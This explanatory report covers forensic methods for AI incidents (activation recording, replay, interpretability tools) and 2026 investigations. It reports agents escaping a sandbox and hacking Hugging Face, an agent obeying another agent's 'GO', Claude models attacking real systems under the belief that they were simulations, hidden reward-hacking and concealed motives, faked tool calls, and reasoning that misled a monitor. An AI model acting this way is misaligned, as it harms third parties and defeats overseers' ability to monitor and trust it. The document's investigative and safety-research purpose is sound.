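Developers can prevent the flips by saving the router's choices. In the method described in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025), the inference engine saves which experts it used for every token at every layer, and the training engine uses the same ones. The training engine still calculates how much weight to give each expert. If R is the saved set of experts and sᵢ is the newly computed score for expert i, then each expert in R receives the weight

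gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ∈R exp(sⱼ),

and every other expert receives zero. *Relax* (2026) found that this reduced the mismatch between the two engines' log-probabilities by about 38% on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model. Most of the mismatch remained, so matching the experts doesn't make a replay exact.

To save these choices, *Miles v0.1* uses one 32-bit number for each chosen expert, at each layer, for nearly every token. For a model with 48 such layers and eight experts per token, this takes 1,536 bytes per token, or about 1.5 gigabytes for a million tokens. Saving the residual stream at all 48 layers would take 128 times as much space if it had 2,048 16-bit numbers per layer. But the router's choices also describe the model's internal state, so a developer that wants to replay a mixture-of-experts model reliably needs to keep a small activation record anyway.

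### Shortcuts, faults and reasoning without words

Some newer models, called hybrids, replace part of the attention mechanism with a running state, a fixed-size summary of the text that the model updates after every token. The model can't reverse these updates to recover an earlier state. *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the state is a deterministic function of its inputs, so replaying them from the beginning will rebuild it. Storing the state often would take a lot of space. In the small model Qwen3.5-4B, one copy takes about 49 MiB, compared with 32 KiB for one token's KV cache.

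Liu and colleagues therefore built a server that, when it resumes from saved text, approximates the state using only a recent part of that text. On two sets of long-document tests, three models kept between 91.4% and 100% of their usual quality on average. In the worse cases, the approximation clearly changed some answers. If a provider used this method, a full replay would give investigators a more accurate state than the model had at the time of the incident. To recover the state the model had, they would need to reproduce the approximation and know when the server used it.

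Hardware faults cause a similar problem. If a defective chip miscalculated a value during the incident, a replay on a working chip wouldn't reproduce the error. Investigators might notice that the replay gives a very low probability to a token the model wrote, but they couldn't recover the faulty value. A stored activation could preserve it if the recorder saved the affected layer.

Replay would be least reliable for a model that reasoned in vectors instead of words. Such a model would feed an activation back into itself as the next input, without first choosing a token. Investigators could recompute its reasoning from the last piece of text, but each small error would affect the next step, and there would be no saved tokens to correct it. If the system added randomness to the vectors, investigators would also need a record of that randomness. The vectors are the equivalent of a written chain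 of thought, so saving them would be part of keeping an ordinary transcript.

### When the model is locked away

Activations can be recomputed only if somebody can run the model. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved used an experimental model that OpenAI had never intended to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

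OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents on July 20. OpenAI's technical report describes how the company then sealed the main model. By July 23, it had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, and it had locked the weights. On July 25, it stopped all training and inference related to the main model, and on July 29 it shut down another version that it had missed. It also moved the saved versions to restricted storage, removed the copies that researchers had been using, and began changing the encryption keys. In a public update on July 28, OpenAI (2026) said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model from research access.

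Outside investigators arrived the following evening. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work of two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Over six days at OpenAI, they examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought. They could query GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about $400,000 of free credits on the analysis. They could not query the main model, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

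OpenAI had good reason to be cautious with a model that had just helped hack two companies, including OpenAI itself. But even with the weights sealed, it was technically possible for OpenAI to replay the transcripts on an isolated computer. This would have been much safer than letting the agents run again, because a replay uses the original tokens and needs no connection to any tools, so the model has no opportunity to act. METR's investigators lacked permission and access, which better storage of the weights would not have given them.

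If OpenAI had recorded and shared the activations, the investigators could have studied them without the model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that decided it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted "GO", with a six-minute deadline, on a message board the agents had set up. The first agent treated the message as authorization and continued. Using examples in the 1,300 transcripts, investigators could have trained a probe to tell OpenAI's instructions apart from other agents' messages, then tested it on the "GO" message. They would have needed only the saved activations and labels for the examples.

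Such a probe might have shown that the agent represented the message as a legitimate instruction, but not whether the agent would have stopped without it. To find that out, investigators would need to resample, which means restarting the model many times from just before it read "GO", with the message removed or reworded, and counting how often the agent still went ahead. Recorded activations can't answer this because they come only from the original run. The investigators could have tried the experiment on GPT-5.6 Sol, but they would have learned how Sol behaves, which may be quite different from how the original model behaves.

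OpenAI did run a live experiment after the incident. It found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold with the standard ChatGPT software and system prompt. This is useful for preventing another incident, but OpenAI's summary doesn't identify the model, so it is unclear how much the result explains about the model OpenAI had sealed. METR's agreed scope also excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, a question that would have required similar experiments.

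Even with the model, a replay of the July runs would have had gaps, because activations can't be recomputed from missing tokens. METR estimated that resets of the agents' computing environments had erased 3–4% of their activity after they found the message board, and some transcripts seemed to end early. An activation recorder could have filled these gaps only by saving its data somewhere the resets didn't affect, and OpenAI could have saved the text there using much less storage.

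The agents had also faked some of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts. METR found that faking calls didn't let agents see any output that was missing from the transcript, so a replay could still show how the model processed the false output, but not what the tool had really done.

### Recovering a model from a device

Sometimes the developer has the original weights, but the model has changed since. Systems that use online learning keep adjusting their weights after deployment, so two devices that started with identical models may end up with different ones. Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychiatry*, developed a way to recover the changed model from the device itself. Their tool, AiP, searches a copy of the device's main memory and GPU memory. It finds Python objects, uses them to locate the lower-level data that makes up the model, and then rebuilds the model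 on the investigator's computer.

AiP recovered all 30 models in tests on standard datasets of small photographs, traffic signs and film reviews. An investigator with the recovered model can compute any activation, and can also try new inputs, which stored activations don't allow. But AiP recovers the weights as they were when somebody copied the memory. If the model kept learning after the incident, these may not be the weights that caused it. AiP would also be harder to use on a large language model spread across many GPUs, and it requires access to the machine, which METR didn't have at OpenAI.

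In most cases, a developer should first save the exact tokens and keep every deployed version of the model runnable. With a mixture-of-experts model, it should also save the router's choices. Storing more activations makes sense mainly when one of these is missing or a replay would be unreliable.

| Situation | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The tokens, weights and software settings are all available | Replay | Investigators can examine any layer, including ones that nobody thought to save |
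| The run was long and nothing seemed wrong at the time | Replay | The transcript takes much less space, and most runs will never need an investigation |
| Investigators want to know what the model would have done otherwise | Keep the model usable | Stored activations cover only the original run |
| The developer has deleted the model or won't let anyone run it | Store | Investigators can still train and apply probes |
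| A mixture-of-experts model ran without saving the router's choices | Store | A replay may use different experts |
| The server approximated the model's running state | Store, unless the log shows how and when | A full replay would compute a different state |
| Investigators suspect a hardware fault | Store | A working chip won't repeat the error |
| The model kept learning after deployment | Store, or save the weights regularly | The current weights may differ from those at the time of the incident |
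| The model reasoned in vectors | Store the vectors | No written tokens exist to keep the replay on course |

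## What can an activation show about why a model acted?

Whether investigators save activations or recompute them, they get long lists of numbers that somebody has to interpret. This is worth the effort only if the numbers contain information about the model's decision that the transcript doesn't.

The transcript is often enough to show why a model acted, because the model explains itself in its chain of thought. But training can make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly) to a model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

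According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions became 26% more common. If those signs reflect the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled and mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

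This was a small run that didn't produce a released model, and even at the end the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts in its reasoning. But an investigator with a single transcript may have no way to tell whether the model left something out.

Leaving the reasoning out of the penalty may not fully solve the problem. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) analyzes an agent that earns a reward for completing its mission and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. In the simplest case, where breaking the rule brings an extra reward R and the monitor catches it with probability p and imposes a penalty C, breaking the rule increases the agent's expected reward whenever R > pC. Baum argues that training under these conditions can also favor motivated reasoning, even if the reward doesn't depend on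 the reasoning. A convenient argument that the rule doesn't apply helps the model reach the action that earns more reward, so training can reinforce both. This is a theoretical argument, but it describes a case in which a model's stated reasons would mislead investigators even if training never penalized its reasoning. Anthropic has retreated from some of its claims about what its models believed during several 2026 incidents, because it had relied only on what the models wrote.

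### Four claims about a deleted database

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to free up disk space but preserve a database called orders_archive. Two hours later, the agent deletes that database. In its written reasoning, the agent mentions only that old files are taking up most of the space. An investigator examines the activations from just before the delete command and finds a strong signal for the concept "protected". The investigator could use this signal to support four claims, each needing more evidence than the one before.

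| Claim | In the example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The information was present | The activations contain something about the instruction to preserve the database | A tool can recover the information, and has done so reliably on other transcripts |
| The model represented it as true | At that moment, the model treated orders_archive as protected | The signal is strong when the protection applies, and weak when the same words appear but it doesn't |
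| The representation influenced the action | Without it, the agent would have been more or less likely to delete the database | Changing the representation changes how often the agent deletes the database |
| The model acted for that reason | The agent deleted the database because it put freeing space above the instruction | The agent's behavior across many variations fits this explanation better than its rivals |

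The information is very likely present, since the instruction is in the text that the model read. To show that the model also treated the instruction as true, the investigator would need transcripts that use almost the same words with a different meaning. For example, the user might have lifted the protection an hour earlier, or the protection might cover a different database. If the signal is just as strong in those transcripts, it only shows that the text mentioned protection.

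A model can also represent something without using it. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) gave a model two similar logic puzzles, one of which contained a contradiction. The model answered "Noor is the youngest" both times, but their tool found the concept "contradiction between the statements" in the activations for the faulty puzzle. Similarly, an agent might represent a database as protected but delete it as it would any other.

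Even if the representation influenced the deletion, the agent might not have decided to ignore the instruction. The warning could have made the name orders_archive more prominent, so that the agent put it in the delete command by mistake. Removing the representation would then prevent the deletion, even though the agent never weighed the instruction against anything. Claims about a model's reasons concern how its behavior depends on what it represents, so the investigator could distinguish these explanations by varying the amount of free disk space. An agent that prioritized freeing space over the instruction should leave the database alone when there is plenty of space, whereas a mix-up over names should be about as common however much space is free.

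### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes an activation in a paragraph of ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models. Each consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an estimate, ĥ, of the original activation. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖². The researchers measure success as

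1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation and E means an average over many examples. A reconstructor that always guessed h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The copies first learned to imitate summaries of text written by another Claude model, which brought them to about 0.3 or 0.4. After the main training, they reached 0.6 to 0.8.

If a description left out too much, the reconstructor couldn't recover the activation from it. But the score doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of this, because the score fell only slightly when they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French.

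The best test of NLAs used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that experimenters had given a hidden motive. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. For instance, it put chocolate in recipes because the study listed this as something reward models prefer. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then audited the model, and succeeded if it discovered the motive behind the odd behaviors. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and no access to the training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

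That is a big improvement, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. The NLA read a layer near the middle of the network, where earlier research had found signs of the motive. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network often mentioned individual biases, but not reward models. If a recorder had saved only that later layer, investigators would have seen the biases but not the motive behind them. A typical winning agent first got the model to show one of its quirks, for example by requesting a recipe, and then applied the NLA to the response. When the agent could search the documents that had given the model its motive, it did well with search alone, and the NLA didn't improve its results.

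The best-known weakness of NLAs is confabulation, meaning that their descriptions can include false claims. One NLA's description of activations from a short rhyme about a rabbit and a carrot quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which didn't appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs were right more often about general themes than about names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. When they deleted one claim at a time from a description, the reconstruction worsened more on average for true claims than for false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify any particular claim. All these checks used claims about the text, which the researchers could compare with the original. An investigator needs claims about what the model was thinking, which can't be checked that way.

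NLAs also miss things. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer and sometimes wrote that the scenario might be a test. The researchers applied the NLA to 50 randomly chosen tokens from each response, and its descriptions revealed this suspicion less often than the written text did. Even tokens next to the written suspicion produced descriptions that didn't mention it. In the database example, an NLA description that omitted the instruction would therefore be weak evidence that the agent had forgotten it.

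An NLA sometimes mainly repeats the text it is supposed to explain. Its descriptions can quote whole sentences from the context, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on their simpler tests with known answers. Investigators should therefore give the transcript alone to a capable model, ask it the question they are using the NLA to answer, and see what the NLA adds.

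### The template lens

The template lens, or T-lens, is a much simpler tool that scores an activation against a list of words or phrases. Researchers first collect the activations that come just before a word, w, in a large body of text. They compare the average of these, μ_w, with the average of all activations, μ. *Template lens*, which accompanies a public version of the tool for the open model Qwen3.6-27B, gives the formula for each word's template:

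t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ).

Σ describes how activations normally vary, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. Multiplying by the inverse gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot. The score for a new activation is t_w·h. A high score for "protected" means the activation resembles those that usually come before that word. The T-lens outputs only scores, so its output can't include a made-up explanation. But the score could be high only because the nearby text is about data protection, and the T-lens can't detect a concept that isn't on the list.

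Gong and colleagues tested the T-lens on five open models with 2,400 sentences for each model to complete. One sentence describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, and stops just before naming the boundary. To answer "event horizon", the model should first identify the unnamed object as a black hole. On average, the T-lens ranked this unstated concept among its top ten for 21.7% of the sentences. The researchers' own method, Concept Lens, did so for 36.6% or 54.5%, depending on which existing tool supplied its initial clues. Concept Lens generates a list of candidate concepts and then scores them against the activation. When the researchers added the correct concept to the list themselves, it reached the top ten for 80.2–98.8% of the sentences, depending on the model and setup.

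An investigator will therefore find it much easier to check a specific suspicion than to discover what the model was representing. But a wrong suspicion could rank just as high as a correct one, so the investigator needs to know how often that happens. These puzzles were also factual, and a hidden goal may be much harder to find than a concept like "black hole".

The T-lens developed out of the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, the tool that showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagging search results as a prompt injection. The J-lens estimates how an activation would, on average across many contexts, change the words the model produces later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports tests of the J-lens on two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. The lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" for a model that exploited the biases of reward models, and "secretly"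 and "trick" for one disposed to write malicious code. The results are encouraging, but the researchers already knew what was wrong with each model, and the same words might tell someone who didn't know much less.

*A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, describes the J-lens as a useful but limited tool for investigating models, mainly for generating hypotheses. One reader who had run their own tests commented that the J-lens was "not yet proven better than word counter".

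### Decoders that answer questions

LatentQA and activation oracles let an investigator ask questions about an activation, such as whether it represents the situation as a test. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the training data for LatentQA comes from conversations in which an initial instruction reveals the right answer. For example, researchers can instruct a model to talk about quantum mechanics, save activations from the conversation, and train a second model to answer questions about the topic from those activations. Activation oracles are trained the same way, and they performed better in their developers' tests when first trained on a more general task, such as reproducing the text that came before an activation.

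This approach is attractive to an investigator with one specific question, but the decoder is trained only on cases where researchers know what an activation should contain. Nobody has a large collection of activations with reliable labels such as "ignored the instruction on purpose", so the decoder has to generalize from questions about topics and personas to questions about motives.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built activation oracles for Opus 4.6 and tested them on cases with known answers, including some in which Opus deliberately gave a bad answer for safety reasons. Oracles first trained as NLAs did better than one trained to answer questions from the start. But simple changes in wording raised or lowered scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a response concerning electronic locks, confidently gave a made-up and unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. On another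 test, some oracles that had been trained on millions of text snippets tried to reproduce the preceding text instead of answering the question. The training recipe was minimal and used one narrow dataset, so a better oracle might avoid some of these failures.

A question can also suggest its own answer. If an investigator asks a decoder whether the agent knew that orders_archive was protected, the question reveals that protection matters, and the decoder can produce a plausible answer based on that. An NLA gets no such hint, so if its description mentions the protection, that is somewhat stronger evidence than a decoder's answer. An investigator using a decoder should at least ask the same question about transcripts in which nobody had protected the database.

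### Changing an activation and watching what happens

None of these tools can show by themselves that a representation influenced an action. A signal might appear in every deletion of a protected database simply because every such transcript contains an instruction to preserve it. To establish influence, someone has to intervene, which means changing the representation and running the model from that point. A common method, called steering, adds a chosen direction, Δ, to the activation:

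h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used steering in a small-scale experiment that resembles the database deletion. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but put a formula in the system prompt that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always chose an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always followed the request. NLA descriptions suggested that the model represented the reward internally, especially at the end of the formula.

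To test this, the researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty. They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and called the difference between the results Δ. Adding Δ at a single token made the model much more likely to choose an odd number, and had more effect than adding a random direction. The random direction is an important control because a large enough disturbance can change a model's behavior whatever it represents. This is fairly good evidence that the reward influenced the choice, at least in a toy setting. However, the behavior was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

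A failed intervention is harder to interpret. In another experiment, Opus 4.6 appeared to plan the rhyme "rabbit" before writing the second line of a couplet. Steering the plan toward "mouse" worked only about half the time, and replacing the whole activation with the reconstructor's edited version had no effect. The same replacement worked on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the plan. The Opus plan may have depended more on another layer or been spread across several tokens. An investigator who tried only the replacement on Opus might have wrongly concluded that the plan had no influence.

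An investigator can't run any of these experiments with only a file of saved activations, because finding the effect of a changed activation requires running the rest of the model. With the file alone, the investigator can test whether information was present, and perhaps whether the model treated it as true. To test whether that information influenced the model's actions, the investigator also needs the weights and permission to run them, which METR's team at OpenAI lacked for the main model in the Hugging Face intrusion.

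An investigator with access to the model can also intervene by editing the transcript and resampling from it. For example, they could delete the instruction to preserve orders_archive and count how often the agent still deletes the database. This doesn't require interpreting activations, but removing a sentence may change several representations at once. Anthropic also warns that a model may continue harmful behavior because it already appears earlier in the transcript, and that simulated tool results can't perfectly reproduce the original environment.

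### False alarms and hindsight

Before treating a signal as evidence, an investigator needs to know how often it appears in innocent cases. Suppose agents delete 100 protected databases, 20 after recognizing the protection and 80 by mistake. A tool detects half of the 20, so it correctly flags 10. If it also flags 1% of the 80 mistakes, it adds about one false alarm, and there is about a 93% chance that the agent in a flagged case recognized the protection. If it flags 25% of the mistakes, it adds 20 false alarms, and the chance falls to 33%.

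The 1% might come from ordinary traffic, and the 25% from cases that closely resemble the incident. A tool that rarely detects "protected" in conversations about cooking could detect it all the time when agents delete databases. Investigators therefore need matched controls, which are transcripts as similar as possible to the incident except for the property being tested. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often Claude suspected a test, they included real conversations that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempts to get around its safeguards. These are a harder control because they look more like safety tests than ordinary conversations do. The NLA also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing tests.

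Searching through many signals after the outcome is known makes false alarms much more likely. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into features, which are learned directions that ideally each match a concept. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) notes that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them uninformative. If an investigator examines 20,000 features, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of looking unusual by coincidence, about 20 will. After a database has disappeared, a feature with a label like "destruction" or "concealment" will seem significant, and investigators will forget the ones with unrelated labels, such as "French cuisine". NLAs have the same problem, since fifty descriptions with five points each contain 250 statements, some of which may sound incriminating by chance.

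Investigators can reduce this risk by writing down which signals they expect before looking at the activations. If they have to search, they can use one part of the evidence to find a promising signal and another part to test it. They can also run the same search on control transcripts and count how often it turns up something equally striking. A single incident may provide too little evidence to split, so the controls matter more.

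### When several weak methods agree

Even with these problems, several weak findings from these tools can together make a fairly strong case, as they often do in criminal trials and medical diagnosis. Suppose an investigator starts with a 20% probability that the agent knowingly ignored the instruction, or odds of 1 to 4. The investigator then gets an NLA description that is three times as likely if the agent knowingly ignored the instruction as if it didn't, and a T-lens score and a decoder's answer that are each twice as likely. If the three findings are independent, the investigator can multiply the odds by 3 × 2 × 2 = 12, which gives 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%.

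The findings may not be independent, though, because all three tools read the same activations. If the tools are all responding to the word "preserve" in the nearby text, their results count as one finding, and the probability rises only to about 43%. Anthropic treats agreement between its NLAs and the T-lens as meaningful evidence that the activations encoded a concept. This is reasonable, but such agreement supports the claim that the information was present much more than any claim about motive. In incident investigations, Anthropic still most trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions, partly because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

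Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they could fail for different reasons. In one test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. They referred to deception only at the token where the model misreported the result, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch and probably hadn't planned to deceive anyone. They then used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributed to an output. The graphs also showed that the model had calculated 491 in advance, and that this answer had outweighed the tool's result.

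Evidence from outside the model can also support an explanation based on its activations. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian, and NLA descriptions mentioned Russian even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that its training data included questions translated into English with the answers left in the original language, and they found examples when they searched the data.

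## What did internal evidence add to the investigations of 2026?

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. It described these incidents on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. At the time, Anthropic thought the models had attacked because they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which uses NLAs and the T-lens as well as methods that don't involve reading activations.

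All the incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into a stranger's server. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

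### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic saw the incidents more as operational failures than as model failures, because the models had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their chains of thought. If that was an honest mistake, the main remedy was to disconnect the test environment properly, but if the models had disregarded good evidence that the targets were real, they needed fixing too. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and their actions reckless, and regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

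Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5. A document in the exercise mentioned that an employee of the fictional company regularly installed a Python package that nobody had registered on PyPI. The model decided to register the name, publish malicious code under it and wait for the employee to install it. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, so it took hundreds of actions to try email providers, search for a phone number and look for cryptocurrency to pay for one. It eventually published three versions of the package. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all apparently run by security companies that scan new packages. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database.

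At action 81, Mythos 5 wrote that PyPI's defenses against bots smelled "like the REAL internet". At the next action, it reasoned that uploading malicious code to the real PyPI would be wrong, then wrote that it was fairly confident this one was simulated. When security scanners installed the package more than a thousand actions later, Mythos 5 treated them as part of a realistic simulation.

To check whether the evidence was too ambiguous, Anthropic showed each tool output from the run to separate instances of Mythos 5, without the preceding text. They classified 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly identified only three outputs, about 1%, as such signs. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%. Three is 1% of about 300, so these percentages seem to cover only part of the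 run, which lasted almost 1,900 actions.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Mythos 5, because Anthropic asked the separate instances whether each output looked real, and nobody asked the model during the run. The prompt had also told the model that it had no internet access, which gave it some reason to distrust what it saw. But an agent that keeps finding evidence against a statement in its instructions should eventually doubt the statement, and Mythos 5 never tested it systematically.

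Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package. After the software replaced the older part of the conversation with a summary for the second time, the figure rose back to about 40%. The summary didn't change whether PyPI was real, so the answers seem to have depended heavily on the text in the model's context.

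Mythos 5's answers also depended on how Anthropic worded the question. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its ordinary answers, but in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that operators wouldn't read. When the model conceded some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, in 56% of cases it fell back on saying it was certain the environment was simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate of the probability that the target was real from 5% to at most 2% after Anthropic challenged it to justify going ahead. At least some of these answers can't have been accurate reports of a stable belief.

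### What resampling showed

If Mythos 5 attacked PyPI only because it thought the site was fake, evidence that the site was real should have made an attack less likely. Anthropic tested this by editing the transcript just before the model committed to its plan and running the model from there. When it added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate information, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model still went ahead with the attack in about 45% of runs, roughly as often as before.

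This is probably the strongest evidence against the July explanation, since it changed what the model wrote about the target but not what the model did. The model did behave differently when Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet. It never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. The belief that PyPI was simulated therefore had some influence, but the model still carried out the attack when it strongly suspected that PyPI was real.

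Another experiment suggested that the model kept going partly because it had already started. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the action. An investigator who looked only at activations from the moment of the upload could easily miss this effect, because it depends on how the model's own recent text changes its response to an instruction.

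Mythos 5's reasoning also misled one of the monitors that Anthropic uses to review transcripts afterward. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the chain of thought, because the claims about a simulation led it to treat the actions as harmless. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the same transcript and left the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

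### What Mythos 5's activations added

Anthropic then looked for signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down. It used the T-lens to score the model's activations for words like "probably" and "perhaps". In unhedged sentences that called the environment simulated, these words had elevated scores at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

The difference is in the expected direction but small. About seven in ten of the elevated positions would have appeared at the control rate anyway. A sentence about a simulation might also involve uncertainty unrelated to whether the simulation is real, such as uncertainty about which command will work next. The T-lens scores the word "perhaps" and can't identify what the model was uncertain about.

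In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated, the NLA description indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic excluded cases where the nearby text contained the word "real" or questioned the simulation, since the NLA could have repeated that text. In one case, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page of Stripe, a payment company, and entered a test card number, but the NLA description referred to a real Stripe Checkout page. In another, the model mentioned the simulation's package index and prepared to connect to a database, and the NLA described the database as real and accessible from the internet.

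The word "real" in these descriptions is ambiguous. A description of a real checkout page might mean that the page had loaded properly instead of returning an error. The word might also have come from the NLA's verbalizer, which is itself a modified Claude model. If an activation contained details of a Stripe page, the verbalizer might have recognized them as genuine and added "real", much as the separate instances did when they saw the tool outputs in isolation. The description would then show that the activation contained evidence of a real system, which everyone already knew, but not that Mythos 5 had concluded the system was real.

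A useful control would be to run the same NLA on properly isolated versions of the exercise, where the model's claims about a simulation are true. If the NLA produced a "real" signal in 15% of comparable actions there, the 19% from the incident would mean very little, whereas a rate of only 2% would make the incident look much more suspicious. Anthropic does not report this rate. The 44 actions also came from a single long run, so they are not 44 independent pieces of evidence.

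Anthropic also looked for signs of rationalization in the answers to its follow-up questions. It generated five sets of NLA descriptions for each of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 described its actions as harmless and its environment as simulated. It counted a signal as stable if at least three of the five sets each showed rationalization at ten or more tokens. About 4% of the answers (103) met this standard. One description referred to the model "building a justification for continuing".

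Anthropic offers an innocent explanation for these signals. The model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, and would probably have continued its attack afterward. "Building a justification for continuing" could therefore accurately summarize the text, whether or not the model believed the argument. The ten-token threshold makes a signal less likely to come from one badly worded description, but it doesn't distinguish a dishonest argument from a sincere one.

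The absence of a stable signal in 96% of answers doesn't show that the model was sincere either, because NLAs can miss things that are present. Anthropic considers the activation results inconclusive on their own but "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal beliefs. That seems about right, or perhaps slightly too strong given the missing control. The results are stronger evidence when combined with the model's contradictory answers, which suggest the same thing and don't depend on an NLA.

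### The research model's excuses

The research model's case shows more clearly how much a comparison group matters. Its original target was set to run for only 24 hours, and it shut down in the middle of the exercise. While looking for the target, the model reached the real internet and used about 50,000 tokens to test whether that internet was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica, then attacked nearby systems that it took to be other competitors' targets. It stopped when it recognized the name of a real company.

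Like Mythos 5, the model was biased in how it read the evidence. Its reasoning treated 31% of the evidence from the testing period as signs of a real system, while a separate instance that saw the same evidence one piece at a time treated 66% that way. Unlike Mythos 5, the model reported this bias when asked. All its answers reported at least some bias, and 28% also concluded that the environment was real.

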